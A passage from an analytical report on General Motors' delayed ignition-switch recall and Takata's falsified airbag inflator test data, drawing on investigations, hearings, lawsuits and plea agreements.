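The averages may well have been accurate and still have missed this case. An issue has no total duration until its recall happens, so an average of completed recalls presumably leaves out every issue still waiting, and it leaves out the slowest ones for longest. If GM's 33-day average for 2012 had covered 20 issues (an invented number), adding the switch, with its 532 days, would have raised the average to about 57 days. A regulator who wanted to detect this kind of delay would have to ask for a list of open investigations and how long each had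 been open. NHTSA got something close to that in its 2014 settlement, which Friedman described as requiring GM to report safety issues while they were still under consideration.

The prosecutors treated these presentations as part of the crime. They accepted that GM might have described its handling of other defects correctly, but the staff who gave the presentations left out the ignition switch, which contradicted that description. Under GM's rules, even the safety director could not disclose a defect before the vice presidents had voted. That helps explain why the staff did not mention the switch. It is a weaker explanation for their assurances to the regulator that GM acted promptly, which they could have left out.

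### Reasons to wait, and the warning GM could have given

Before a recall, GM's staff wanted an affordable remedy that customers would accept, enough parts to carry it out, and a "complete root cause" that explained why the newer cars were safe. In December 2013 the Quality director argued that rushing would be the worst thing GM could do to its customers. NHTSA would announce a safety defect on its website some time before GM could repair the cars. Owners would learn that their airbags might fail, and many would still have to drive to work. A hasty repair that didn't hold would be worse still, because GM would have to call the same owners back and some would not come.

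GM also had some reason to want a complete root cause before it issued a recall. Weak and strong switches shared a part number, so until GM understood the 2006 change, it couldn't be certain that a replacement switch from stock was any better than the one it replaced. GM also needed to know which cars to recall. The later Cobalts seemed safe, but engineers who couldn't explain why had good reason to hesitate before telling owners that they were.

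These are reasons to take care over the repair, but GM could have warned drivers before the repair was ready. In 2005 it had publicly advised Cobalt drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. In 2012 it could have repeated that advice for a far more urgent reason, offered every owner the key insert it had designed years before, and included any model year it was unsure about. A warning would have cost very little, although it would not have prevented every crash, because some owners would have ignored the letter and a knee could still have knocked the key.

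GM could also have stopped certifying used cars that had the weak switch, which required neither a new part nor an explanation of why model years differed. Its dealers went on selling these certified cars until at least May 2013, about 800 in all.

In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died near Roxton Pond, Quebec, when his 2007 Cobalt left the road and hit trees. The driver's airbag did not open, and the car's recorded power mode was Accessory. His death, 13 months after the torque tests, appears to be the last of the 15 that GM acknowledged. Nobody can know whether he would have heeded a warning.

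The law made it hard for GM to warn owners first and recall the cars later. After sending a letter saying that the airbags might not deploy, GM would have found it very hard to claim that it had not yet decided the defect was safety-related, so in practice a warning would have started a recall. That helps explain why GM did neither, but it's not much of a justification, because the law is meant to ensure that owners hear of such a defect promptly.

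What GM did during the 20 months also fits its three reasons badly.

- **Root cause.** After May 2012 GM's engineers ran no further tests to compare the older Cobalts' switches with the newer ones. Yet when a plaintiffs' lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with X-rays of both versions in April 2013, he collected two switches the next day, took them apart and saw the difference.

- **Parts.** On October 30, 2013, the investigator asked a colleague who ordered parts what new switches for the Cobalts would cost. GM's staff may have asked before, but this is a very basic question to be asking 17 months after the tests.

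- **Scope.** The first recall, on February 7, 2014, left out the Ion, although the engineers had tested Ions in May 2012. Some at GM thought that the other models' electronics and switch position made them less dangerous. Others blamed an error in collecting the Ion's crash data. After heavy criticism in the press, the vice presidents' committee met again on February 24, and GM added the Ion and three other models the next day.

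GM spent much of the 20 months trying to define the recall precisely, still got it wrong, and then corrected the mistake in 18 days under pressure. Preparing parts and checking a repair might justify a delay of some weeks, or perhaps a few months if GM had warned owners at the start, but not 20 months without a warning.

### The nod and the salute

Valukas's witnesses had names for two of GM's habits. In the "GM nod", as Barra described it to him, everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan but no one intends to carry it out. Time quotes that definition along with the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others to show that the responsibility belongs elsewhere. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes Valukas as saying that "a proliferation of committees" had made it possible to avoid responsibility in this way, but he was discussing the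 committees that rejected a new switch in the 2004 inquiry, when GM did not yet see a safety problem.

The GM salute also describes how people behaved in 2012 and 2013. The investigator was waiting for the electrical engineers and later for the outside expert. The champions were waiting for studies, and the vice presidents were waiting for a proposal that would satisfy the Quality director. Each of them could name someone else whose work had to come first, and in most cases that would have been true.

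The nod is harder to establish. When a meeting ends in agreement and no action follows, the people involved may never have meant to carry out the plan, or they may have meant to and got stuck. The long gaps between meetings and the late question about parts could be signs of either. Neither the nod nor the salute explains the decision to keep the case out of the formal process, since people at GM could have done both inside it.

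### Disorganisation or concealment

In GM's release on the Valukas report, a copy of which is kept by the Center for Auto Safety, Barra said the report revealed no conspiracy by the company to cover up the facts. Tim Murphy, who chaired the House inquiry, summed up the finding as "incompetence and neglect". He called this in many ways more troubling than a cover-up, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing. Fifteen months after the Valukas report, prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA.

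The two conclusions conflict less than their wording suggests. A conspiracy to cover up the defect would normally mean a plan, reaching fairly high in the company, to hide it for good. The prosecutors alleged more narrowly that certain employees knew about the defect from the spring of 2012 and meant to disclose it eventually, but kept it out of the normal process to buy time. These employees feared for GM's business and wanted an answer ready for every question that NHTSA, the press and customers might ask. Meanwhile, in the prosecutors' account, GM's staff misled NHTSA about how the company dealt with such problems. Bad organisation would have made all of this easier.

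Jenner & Block had free access to GM's staff and collected more than 41 million documents, so its report is a strong source on who received which message and when. But it could not compel testimony, and much of the dispute is about what people intended. Valukas said that he had tested employees' statements against the documents and other witnesses' accounts. He also told the Senate that he was leaving it to government officials, and perhaps judges and juries, to assess the witnesses' credibility and any civil or criminal guilt. "No cover-up" therefore has to mean that he found no evidence of one.

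Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, was already GM's outside counsel. Insurance Journal reported that Barra and the board hired him for an investigation that extended to Barra's own office. Carl Tobias, a law professor, thought him a good choice because a former US attorney would not sacrifice his reputation for GM, Michigan Public reported. The report's harshness on engineers and middle managers supports Tobias's view, but it is weaker support for the report's findings about Barra and the board, who commissioned it.

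Valukas concluded that Barra and other top officials had known few details. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat at the House hearing, pointed out that at least one high-level executive working on a solution had reported directly to Barra, then in charge of product development. Friedman said senior executives had received detailed briefings in 2012. None of this proves that Barra knew. Barra told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that critical information had been kept from senior management, but that is accurate only if "senior" is defined narrowly, because a vice president had chaired the meeting of May 15, 2012.

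The prosecutors could use a grand jury, and GM admitted to their account of the facts, including that some of its staff took "affirmative steps" to keep the switch out of the normal process. The admission is good evidence because it went against GM's own interest, but GM and the prosecutors negotiated the text. GM signed it in return for a deferred prosecution, promised never to contradict it, and did not plead guilty. No court heard the employees explain why they kept the switch out of the normal process, so nobody has tested whether they were hiding the problem or only wanted to finish their preparations first.

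On the available evidence, the prosecutors' account explains the 532 days better than disorganisation does. Disorganisation could cause a slow investigation, missed connections and long gaps between meetings, but it is a less convincing reason for experienced safety staff to leave a defect they knew was deadly out of the weekly review, where they routinely took lesser problems.

Prosecutors charged only the company. The agreement protected only GM and its subsidiaries, so prosecutors could still charge employees, but they do not appear to have done so. GM dismissed 15 people and disciplined five others, according to NAFUSA. Those dismissed included a regulatory affairs vice president and a senior product liability lawyer. Any one of them would have been difficult to prosecute, because until the issue reached the three vice presidents, everyone who knew about the switch could correctly say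 that telling NHTSA was not their decision.

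## How lawsuits and lawyers affected what General Motors did

People injured in Cobalts, and the families of people killed in them, were making claims against GM years before the recall, which gave GM's lawyers an early view of the defect. The litigation prolonged the delay in some ways and shortened it in others. GM settled the claims one at a time, its legal department did not pass on warnings from outside lawyers, and a lawsuit held up the engineers' investigation for some months. But GM's lawyers also pushed the engineers to start investigating, and a lawyer for a dead driver's family exposed the change to the switch that GM's investigators had missed.

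### Tennessee: an "anomaly" and a settlement

In December 2009, a 25-year-old nursing student died in a head-on collision in Tennessee. The airbags in her 2006 Cobalt had not opened, and the car's recorded power mode was Off. According to the facts GM admitted to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, a GM engineer told the company's legal staff that the Off position had disabled the airbags and that some "anomaly" in the crash-sensing system had put the car in that mode. By early 2011, some GM lawyers knew that several of their airbag cases involved an ignition switch anomaly, though nobody had yet traced it to the switch's weak torque.

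Law360's *King & Spalding Again Implicated In GM Ignition Switch MDL* (2015) reports on a complaint quoting a letter from King & Spalding, the outside firm defending GM. The letter concerned a 25-year-old who had died in a 2006 Cobalt, which matches the Tennessee crash. The plaintiffs said that the letter described the same anomaly in other Cobalts as "clear evidence of defect", and that the firm had known of the death since October 2010.

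The anomaly exposed GM to punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct. GM settled the case three months later. Only days earlier, a crash in South Carolina had seriously injured a girl of 15 who was driving her mother's 2007 Cobalt, and the airbag had not opened. GM's engineers suggested that the same sort of anomaly was the cause.

A lawyer defending a single claim mostly estimates what a jury would award. Good evidence of a defect raises that estimate and gives the company more reason to settle before trial. After the settlement, nobody working on the claim needs the evidence, and it goes no further unless somebody takes it to the engineers. The cases with the strongest evidence of a defect can therefore close soonest. Senator Claire McCaskill called this "whack-a-mole" at a July 2014 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining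 Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015).

### Two meetings that the lawyers called

The GM attorney mainly responsible for airbag claims took the evidence to the engineers, worried that Product Investigations was paying too little attention to the anomaly. Members of the legal department took what the statement of facts calls the "unusual step" of arranging a meeting with that group for July 27, 2011. Before the meeting, the group's senior manager wrote to a colleague that the problem was "ugly" and would be difficult to investigate.

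At the meeting, John Sprague, the engineer who tracked these airbag failures, showed photographs of three of the worst Cobalt crashes, including the one in Tennessee. He pointed out that in many of these crashes the power mode had been Accessory or Off. Afterwards, the senior manager assigned an investigator. When the investigator had achieved little by March 2012, the airbag attorney called the second meeting, held on March 15. The first salvage yard tests followed two weeks later.

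The lawyers deserve credit for both meetings, though it is odd that the first one was unusual. Sprague had been tracking these crashes for four years, and he worked principally with lawyers. The two departments shared some information, since someone from Product Investigations had heard about the power mode in one fatal crash in 2009, but GM seems to have had no routine way to start an engineering investigation when its lawsuits showed a pattern.

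### Virginia: the plaintiffs find the bulletin

Two weeks before the Tennessee crash, a 35-year-old woman in Virginia suffered serious head injuries and broken ribs in a 2005 Cobalt. The car's power mode was Accessory, and its airbags did not open. Around spring 2012, the plaintiffs in her case found GM's 2005 service bulletin on the keys and attributed the airbag failure to the switch it described. GM's airbag attorney saw that the bulletin might be relevant.

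On June 12 the plaintiffs' expert reported that the switch was responsible, citing the bulletin and the Indiana University study of the 2006 Wisconsin crash. GM's outside lawyers passed his report to the airbag attorney in early July. Later that month the attorney sent the Indiana study to the safety lawyer, the senior manager of Product Investigations, and Sprague. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that GM did not have the study until the plaintiffs' expert supplied it, although it was publicly available.

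GM already had the Wisconsin trooper's report on the same crash. Valukas testified that the company's claims administrator had put it in a "rumor file". A paralegal took it out to send a copy to NHTSA, and nobody in GM's legal department opened it again until about March 2014. Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel, said he understood from the Valukas report that the usual search terms would not have found the trooper's report.

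GM's lawyers discussed the Virginia expert's report at a meeting in late July 2012. A newly hired attorney asked why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. The others explained that the engineers were looking into the problem but did not yet have a solution, and the new attorney concluded that the legal department had done all it could. The explanation didn't answer the question, because GM had a duty to notify NHTSA whether or not it had a repair.

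### Georgia: X-rays of two switches

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 after her 2005 Cobalt lost power and veered into oncoming traffic. Her family approached a lawyer, Lance Cooper, in February 2011, according to Claims Journal. Cooper had good reason to concentrate on the switch, because his case was about the loss of power steering and nobody claimed that her front airbag should have opened. He obtained the service bulletin, demanded documents about the switch and asked whether GM had ever changed its design. GM denied making any change that would affect the switch's torque.

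On April 29, 2013, Cooper questioned DeGiorgio, the switch's engineer, in a deposition (testimony under oath before a trial). He showed DeGiorgio X-rays of Melton's switch and of the visibly longer plunger in a switch from a later Cobalt. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart and realised that he must have ordered the change himself. He has said that he told his boss and another supervisor, and that they advised him to let the legal department handle it.

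GM now had the explanation its investigators had lacked for a year. The safety lawyer learned what had happened at the deposition. Product Investigations had already asked for an outside expert to find out why only the older cars were affected, and the safety lawyer approved one on about May 2. But GM hired the expert in connection with the Georgia lawsuit. The investigator and his senior manager took no part in meetings with the expert until he presented his conclusions, after the case had settled, and the investigator understood that he should pause his own work.

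GM has not admitted a motive for this arrangement, but it may have wanted to protect the expert's findings from the plaintiffs. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and a related rule protects much of what a company's experts prepare for a lawsuit. Cooper might have been able to question an engineer who had attended the expert's meetings.

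The expert confirmed by July that the switches differed. On July 22, King & Spalding urged GM to settle. Philip Holladay, a lawyer at the firm, warned of a "substantial adverse verdict" if a jury heard how long GM had known about the defect, according to Claims Journal. GM settled at the end of August for $5 million.

The lawsuit held up the investigator for about four months, a period that included the fatal crash in Quebec. But it can't account for most of the delay, because 342 of the 532 days before the first formal review had already passed when Cooper first showed anyone his X-rays. Without the X-rays, GM might have spent even longer looking for the difference between the model years.

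Holladay's side of the correspondence also shows how a lawsuit can discourage a company from investigating. His firm listed GM's old engineering inquiries and its current investigation among the things that had helped Cooper build his case. An engineer who read that could reasonably conclude that opening an inquiry creates evidence. The record was so damaging, however, because GM had studied the problem for nine years without fixing it. Each further month of delay made the record worse, which was a reason for an immediate recall, but GM's lawyers used these facts to settle one case.

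Settling lawsuits was not clearly cheaper than replacing the switches. Eight settlements of $5 million would have cost more than the $37.7 million that GM later estimated for new switches, even without punitive damages. The first settlement also did not end the Georgia case. Cooper asked a judge in May 2014 to reopen it, as Claims Journal's *Lawyer Wants to Revive GM Ignition Switch Death Lawsuit* (2014) reports, and the family later settled with GM a second time. The family's lawyers then said the documents they had obtained contradicted Valukas and showed a cover-up, according to the ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*.

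### Meetings without notes and a list of 69 words

Fear of lawsuits also affected what GM's staff wrote down. A number of employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The team found no order against taking notes. Employees had apparently passed the idea on to one another for years. The lack of notes would have been particularly harmful in 2012 and 2013, when a succession of executives took over the informal meetings about the switch and each needed to know what the last one had decided.

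GM training slides from 2008 listed 69 words for employees to avoid in writing, including "defect" and "safety". GM's rationale was that staff should state facts and leave out their judgments. This rationale has some merit. "Defect" is also a legal term, and an engineer who uses it for a rattling trim panel creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can use. Most engineering reports would also be better if engineers wrote "the key turned at 9 newton-centimetres" instead of "this switch is terrible".

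But the duty to notify NHTSA depends on those same two words, "defect" and "safety." An employee who avoids them can describe a fault precisely without telling the reader that it may require a recall. NHTSA attached the material to its 2014 consent order and required GM's training to expressly disavow statements of this kind. That requirement does not expire with the rest of the order.

The list probably explains little of why GM recalled the Cobalt late, although the slides are some evidence of what the company worried about. GM's engineers had classified the stalls as a non-safety problem in 2004, and GM had removed "stall" from its bulletin in 2005, three years before the slides. In 2011, the senior manager still called the airbag failures "ugly" in writing.

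The worry was realistic. After GM published the Valukas report, several plaintiffs' lawyers said it had given them the names of dozens of employees whose failures to act pointed to negligence, according to Claims Journal's *Plaintiff Lawyers Review GM Report Looking to Bolster Negligence Suits* (2014). In some experiments, mock jurors have also punished firms more heavily for having analysed a risk in advance.

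### "I first learned" in February 2014

McCaskill counted four occasions on which outside lawyers had warned GM about punitive damages. Set beside the engineers' progress, they look like this.

| Warning | What GM's engineers were doing |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | Product Investigations has not yet assigned an investigator |
| July 2011 | The lawyers hold their first meeting with Product Investigations |
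| April 2012 | Engineers have just found that the key turns too easily |
| April 2013 | Cooper's X-rays reveal the changed switch |

Millikin, who had been general counsel throughout, told the senators that he first learned of the Cobalt's defective switch in the first week of February 2014 and would have acted earlier if he had known. When McCaskill went through the warnings, he agreed that GM as a company had received them. He also agreed that nobody had told the board about them, that GM had set aside no money for punitive damages, and that it had disclosed nothing about the defect to the Securities and Exchange Commission before the recall.

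McCaskill called this "either gross negligence or gross incompetence" on a lawyer's part and asked why Millikin still had his job. Barra replied that Millikin was a man of high integrity who had a system in place, and that senior lawyers who had since left GM had not brought this case to him. McCaskill answered that a system in which four such warnings failed to reach the general counsel was itself incompetent. McCaskill's argument is stronger because, although Barra's defence makes it believable that Millikin didn't know, he ran the department and could have required his staff to report such warnings to him.

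Senator Richard Blumenthal said that GM's lawyers had "actually enabled cover-up, concealment, deceit, and even fraud". He expected the criminal investigation to find them culpable, but prosecutors charged only the company. Some of the lawyers' actions, such as calling the 2011 and 2012 meetings, are also hard to reconcile with an intent to hide the defect. Plaintiffs later made a similar accusation against King & Spalding. In 2015 they asked a court to lift attorney-client privilege on the grounds that GM had used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud, which GM denied, according to Sommers Schwartz's *General Motors and King & Spalding Accused of Concealing Defective Ignition Switches* (2015), a page by one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

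### Secrecy, or nobody's duty to pass it on

Legal secrecy probably helped to keep the investigator away from the expert in 2013. Private settlements also kept NHTSA and other Cobalt owners from learning what GM's lawyers knew about the Tennessee crash.

Inside GM, though, the important facts mostly did get from the lawyers to the engineers. Sprague showed Product Investigations the power modes in 2011, and the airbag attorney forwarded the Indiana study in 2012. The safety lawyer attended the main meetings of both the lawyers and the engineers. According to ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, the settlement committees included lawyers from the group that handled safety issues as well as those who handled litigation. Privilege did not prevent any of this, and it would not have prevented a lawyer from showing King & Spalding's warnings to Millikin or the board, because GM was the client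 that the privilege protected.

GM had no rule requiring anyone to do so. Professional rules generally require a company's lawyers to report a serious violation of law to higher authority, but mainly when they know of one, and GM's lawyers could tell themselves that the engineers were still investigating. Millikin's own reforms suggest where the gap was. He began requiring his staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before settlement or trial, so that he could check for open engineering issues. If that rule had existed earlier, the Tennessee case would have reached him about three years before the recall.

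The lack of a duty to escalate appears to have done more harm than secrecy inside GM, while secrecy appears to have done more harm outside the company. Escalation might not have been enough, however. A vice president heard the case against the switch in May 2012, and GM still took more than 20 months to issue the recall. The general counsel might also have asked for further study if told of the problem in 2010.

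### What the lawsuits leave out

Much of what is known about GM's delay came out because people sued, but the lawsuits are not a representative sample of the crashes. All three cases involved Cobalts, and a family whose relative had died in a Saturn Ion had no power-mode reading to show a lawyer. All three crashes happened after GM's 2009 bankruptcy, which GM said had freed it from financial responsibility for earlier crashes. The Center for Auto Safety complains that Valukas ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury in the recalled models that GM had reported to NHTSA by the end of 2013. Many of those claims presumably had nothing to do with the switch, but they are a much broader record than a handful of lawsuits.

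Lawsuits also tend to uncover only what somebody wrote down and an opponent thought to request, so the record is more likely to include a striking email than a conversation at a meeting where nobody took notes. Outside lawyers' warnings need particular care. In his letter, Holladay was predicting what a jury would think and trying to persuade his client to settle, so he had good reason to dwell on the worst case.

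A more serious gap is that McCaskill counted only the warnings about this switch, not all the warnings about punitive damages that GM's outside lawyers gave. Without the total, it is hard to say how clear a signal GM's lawyers missed. If the outside lawyers mentioned punitive damages in only a few cases a year, four warnings about one switch should have alarmed anyone who saw them together. The four would have been much harder to pick out among hundreds of such warnings, most of them about cars with nothing wrong.

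## What Takata's tests showed and what it reported

General Motors had mostly accurate evidence about its switch, but the people who had it often didn't share it or act on it. Takata's staff altered the evidence before customers saw it. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test results on its inflators from about 2000 to 2015. Carmakers relied on those results when they bought the inflators, and still had the results on file when the first inflators burst on the road.

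Most of the detail comes from two documents. The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2017) includes a statement of facts that Takata admitted. The other document is a history that lawyers for Takata's American subsidiary, TK Holdings (2016), wrote for NHTSA, which required it. The history is much more detailed, but Takata was under criminal investigation at the time, and the lawyers presented the company's side of each dispute.

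### How a supplier tests an inflator

The US government sets no requirements for testing inflators. Each carmaker writes its own specification, and the supplier tests its inflators against that specification in three rounds.

1. Design validation checks that prototypes meet the specification.

2. Production validation checks that inflators from the production line meet it too. The carmaker usually requires a passing report before production can start.

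3. Lot acceptance tests check a sample from each batch once mass production is running.

In the basic test, engineers fire an inflator inside a sealed tank and record how the pressure rises. If the pressure is too low, the bag fills too slowly to protect anyone, and if it is too high, the canister may burst. Engineers first bake some inflators, or repeatedly heat and cool them, to simulate years in a car.

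A supplier whose inflator fails a test can correct the fault and test again, which takes time, or ask the carmaker to approve a "deviation" from the specification, which means disclosing the failure. According to the statement of facts, Takata's executives often falsified the results instead, because the inflators kept failing and the production deadlines were fixed.

### Three ruptures missing from a report

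Readers can use TK Holdings' history to follow one falsified report from testing to the carmaker that received it. The report covered the PSDI, Takata's first driver airbag inflator to use ammonium nitrate. The history does not name the carmaker, but the recalls it describes show that it was Honda.

In February 2000, four months before production was due to start, the carmaker told Takata to use propellant wafers in a "batwing" shape. Takata preferred a "shark fin" shape because it feared that batwings would vary in density and so burn unevenly. The two rounds of validation normally took more than three months, and the production line for batwings did not exist yet, so Takata ran the production validation on wafers from a research press in Michigan. This test could not show what wafers from the production line would be like. Takata told the carmaker where the test wafers came from, but it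 was less open about the results.

| When | What Takata's tests showed | What Takata told the carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | No ruptures, but some pressures outside the specification | The inflators complied |
| Late May 2000 | Three inflators ruptured | Nothing about the ruptures |
| June 23, 2000 | Testing had ended and production was starting | A final report without the ruptures, and with other figures that did not match the data |
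| November 2000 to March 2001 | After a change to the propellant, no ruptures in a full retest | Nothing about the retest |
| July 2007, after ruptures on the road | The 2000 failures were still in Takata's files | "No issues noted" in the validation reports |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the omission mattered. Suppose Takata had fired 60 inflators and three had ruptured. If only one inflator in 1,000 were liable to burst, the chance of three or more ruptures would be about 1 in 30,000, so the result would have been strong evidence of a fault. By leaving out the three ruptures, Takata replaced it with weak evidence that there was no fault. Even if one inflator in 20 were liable to burst, 60 firings would produce no rupture about 5 per cent of the time.

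Takata's engineers investigated the ruptures. They suspected the fuel in the propellant, which the company had begun to mill more finely so that the powder would flow better through the press. Takata stopped milling it in October 2000, and the retest went well. But inflators made with milled fuel since June were already in cars. In early 2001 some engineers considered whether these were dangerous and apparently reached no conclusion. A carmaker that knew about the ruptures would have had good reason to insist that Takata settle the question.

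Two Takata employees, Trimble and Sheridan, also wrote internal reports in the autumn of 2000. Trimble gave the true results, and Sheridan listed data in the June report that were wrong, mislabelled or nonexistent. Nobody appears to have acted on either report or sent it to the carmaker.

Takata maintains that these failures were unrelated to the later deaths, and it has good evidence that the milled fuel, at least, was not the cause. The first inflators to burst on the road in 2007 contained unmilled fuel, and a Georgia Tech statistician whom Takata consulted found no difference in rupture rates between the two kinds. The carmakers' specifications also did not reproduce the years of heat and humidity that degrade the propellant. The June 2000 report therefore probably did not conceal the cause of the deaths.

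That does not make the falsification harmless. Takata admitted in its plea that if carmakers had known the true data, they would have insisted on a solution or refused the inflators. Either response could have kept many of the inflators out of cars, even if the carmaker's reason had nothing to do with humidity.

### A rupture in Switzerland

The omissions continued with the next model, the PSDI-4. In August and December 2002, Takata's reports to its customers omitted pressure curves that were outside the specification. In May 2003, a PSDI-4 ruptured in a car in Switzerland.

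Takata blamed the failure on an extra wafer of propellant. Its engineers could reproduce the damage only by overfilling an inflator, and the equipment that should have detected an extra wafer on that production line would crush it instead. New operators were also working the day the inflator was made. In July 2003 Takata told the carmaker it was confident of this explanation, and then improved the checks. This was a reasonable investigation for a single failure.

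Fortune's *Takata Failed to Report 2003 Air Bag Rupture to NHTSA* (2016) reports that Takata acknowledged not telling NHTSA about a 2003 airbag rupture. The company had an obvious opportunity to do so in November 2009, when NHTSA was investigating the first recalls and asked whether Takata had sold similar inflators to anyone else. Takata replied in February 2010 that about 448 PSDI-4 inflators in US cars had come from the same production process as some of the recalled ones. It added that it knew of "no reported incidents involving malfunctions of these inflators".

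A Takata engineer later considered whether the answer was incomplete and decided that it was accurate, because the 448 inflators were made in October 2001 and the Swiss one that December. The answer was true of those 448, but it misled NHTSA. The agency was trying to find out how far the problem extended, and a rupture in an inflator of the same model made two months later was relevant even if Takata believed it had a different cause. In October 2015, the chronology that Borris (2015) presented for NHTSA in *Supplemental Statement for the Record* still began the history of ruptures in May 2004.

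### "XX-ing" the data, and the engineers who objected

Three Takata executives used the term "XX-ing" for removing or altering bad test results before a customer saw them. The statement of facts quotes their emails. In February 2004, one of them wrote that he was "manipulating" test data for an inflator. A year later, two of them agreed that they had "no choice", and in April 2005 one told a junior engineer, "Please do XX". In June, another wrote that they needed to "cross the bridge together".

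Other employees objected in writing during the same period. Minority staff working for Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published some of these objections in February 2016. In August 2004, an engineering manager in Michigan complained that colleagues were being sent test data that they could "selectively modify" for Asian customers. "How do we make this stop?" he asked. Takata told the Senate staff that it could not substantiate the allegation and had found no manipulation of the data for the inflator in question.

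The most specific protest is a January 2005 memo from Bob Schubert, an airbag production engineer, to Al Bernat, the group vice president for engineering and quality assurance. Schubert listed eight changes to the original validation reports on another inflator, the PSDI-5. Some turned failing results into passing ones, and others removed tests. Sometimes his colleagues had changed results that already met the specification, for no stated reason. Takata replied that his examples did not directly relate to the ruptures or to the PSDI-5 inflators it later recalled. That reply addresses whether the changes caused injuries, but Schubert had complained that the customer was getting false data.

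An email exchange from October 2006 is weaker evidence. An engineering manager wrote that colleagues had "cherry picked" validation reports and pressured someone into creating fictitious ones. A quality manager in Mexico warned that a customer who audited the records would find many failures, as many as 38 per cent in some weeks. Takata called the allegations overblown and said the writers had no first-hand knowledge. Angry emails often exaggerate, and this exchange alone would not establish fraud.

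Former employees have also alleged that Bernat had airbag parts destroyed in 2000 and 2004 after they failed tests, according to the Senate staff. The *New York Times* reported this account in 2016. The statement of facts does not mention the allegation, so it has much less support than the altered reports.

Takata set up a compliance committee and a whistleblower hotline around 2006, when it became a public company. Neither uncovered the falsification, although employees discussed it openly in emails and had complained to senior managers at the US subsidiary. Senior executives knew of at least some of it by 2009. Until 2015, Takata disciplined nobody for it, and the people most involved kept their posts or were promoted.

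### Good results for Honda after the first recalls

By 2010 Honda had recalled cars with Takata inflators several times, and two people had died in 2009. A 2010 Takata presentation covered tests of an experimental inflator, the SDI-X 1.7. Engineers had pumped water into the casings until they burst, to measure how much pressure they could withstand. They found that the bursting pressure varied a great deal, the safety margin was much smaller than before, and the welds had problems.

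The presentation stated that Takata's staff in Japan had received these results, "altered them and reported good results to Honda", which now wanted to use the design. A slide headed "Reporting Fidelity" compared the real data with the data Honda had received. According to the Senate staff, Takata had left out some values and fabricated others.

Takata told the staff that the design never went into production, so these false results probably led to no injuries. But they suggest that the recalls had not ended the practice. Takata later made the more serious admission that after inflators began to rupture on the road in about 2008, its executives kept withholding true test data from carmakers, including data on ruptures during testing.

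### A dispute over whom a recall would protect

The 2013 warning was about the explanation for a recall, not a test report. That March, Takata was preparing to recall passenger inflators and had two theories about which ones were dangerous. One was that some presses had run while the device that rejects badly pressed wafers was switched off. The other was that workers had left propellant in damp air over weekends.

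A director in Takata's inflator organisation thought both theories were wrong. The first was that too little powder had gone into the press. That should have made the weak wafers light too, but almost none of the weak wafers he had examined were light. The second conflicted with production records, which showed that the propellant in the three ruptured inflators had not been on the line before a shutdown. He wrote in his notes that the recall would include sound inflators or miss suspect ones, and that this might violate "our moral obligation to protect the public".

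The director took his objections to the senior vice president for quality assurance and refused to attend any meeting where Takata would present the recall's scope. His superior replied that someone else would go, but did not indicate that anything would be corrected. The director also felt obliged to report the matter to the vice president for human resources.

TK Holdings' history confirms the disagreement but adds that other engineers considered the theories sound. Later events supported the director on the scope of the recall. More inflators ruptured outside the ranges already recalled, and Takata eventually had to recall far more. That doesn't show that his colleagues knew in March 2013 that they were wrong. But in his notes he also called part of the case "a blatant misrepresentation of the production records". If that is accurate, this was more than an honest technical disagreement.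 Even if it isn't, a carmaker deciding which customers to warn would have wanted to know that one of Takata's own experts rejected the explanation.

### What Takata paid and what it admitted

NHTSA settled with Takata in a consent order on November 3, 2015. The agency described the five-day deadline as starting when a maker "knew or should have known" of a possible defect, so a company could not postpone it by declining to decide whether a defect existed. NHTSA found indications that Takata had missed the deadline in six recalls, issued incomplete or inaccurate test reports, and failed to correct inaccurate information, including in a January 2012 presentation to the agency. IndustryWeek's *Takata Fined $200 Million over Faulty Airbags by US* (2015) quotes NHTSA as accusing Takata of a "conscious decision" not to report two incidents.

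Takata admitted only that it had not given timely notice of "certain information potentially relevant" to the defects, and said it had not believed at the time that notice was required. The Department of Transportation nevertheless announced that the company had admitted knowing of a defect and failing to issue a timely recall.

The civil penalty was $200 million, then a record, but Takata had to pay only $70 million of it unconditionally, in instalments up to October 2020. It would owe another $60 million if it missed deadlines for phasing out the inflators, and the remaining $70 million if it signed new contracts for them or had committed violations it had not disclosed. NHTSA also required an independent monitor for five years and a report on Takata's internal decisions and safety lapses.

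Takata admitted much more in the criminal case. It agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to one count of wire fraud, and a court sentenced it that February. It owed $1 billion, including a $25 million fine and $975 million in restitution. The sentencing guidelines called for a fine of at least $771 million, but prosecutors accepted less because Takata could not afford both that and restitution. The restitution consisted of $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers, which was due only after another company had taken Takata over.

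When the Justice Department announced Takata's plea, it also announced charges against three Takata executives. Each faced one count of conspiracy and five of wire fraud, according to Automotive Fleet's *Takata Pleading Guilty to Wire Fraud*. They are presumably the three who wrote the "XX" emails. The company's plea did not protect individuals, and the department said it was still investigating them. The three executives had not stood trial when the court sentenced Takata, so nobody with a reason to dispute the company's admissions about them had done so.

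### What the Senate staff inferred

The Senate staff published their selection of emails almost a year before the plea. They had reviewed thousands of documents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congressional Investigation Finds Widespread Manipulation of Takata Airbag Inflator Test Data*, and attached five exhibits. The selection can prove what particular people wrote, but not how common such messages were. Readers can check some of the staff's inferences against the plea.

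| What the staff inferred in 2016 | How Takata replied | What Takata admitted in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
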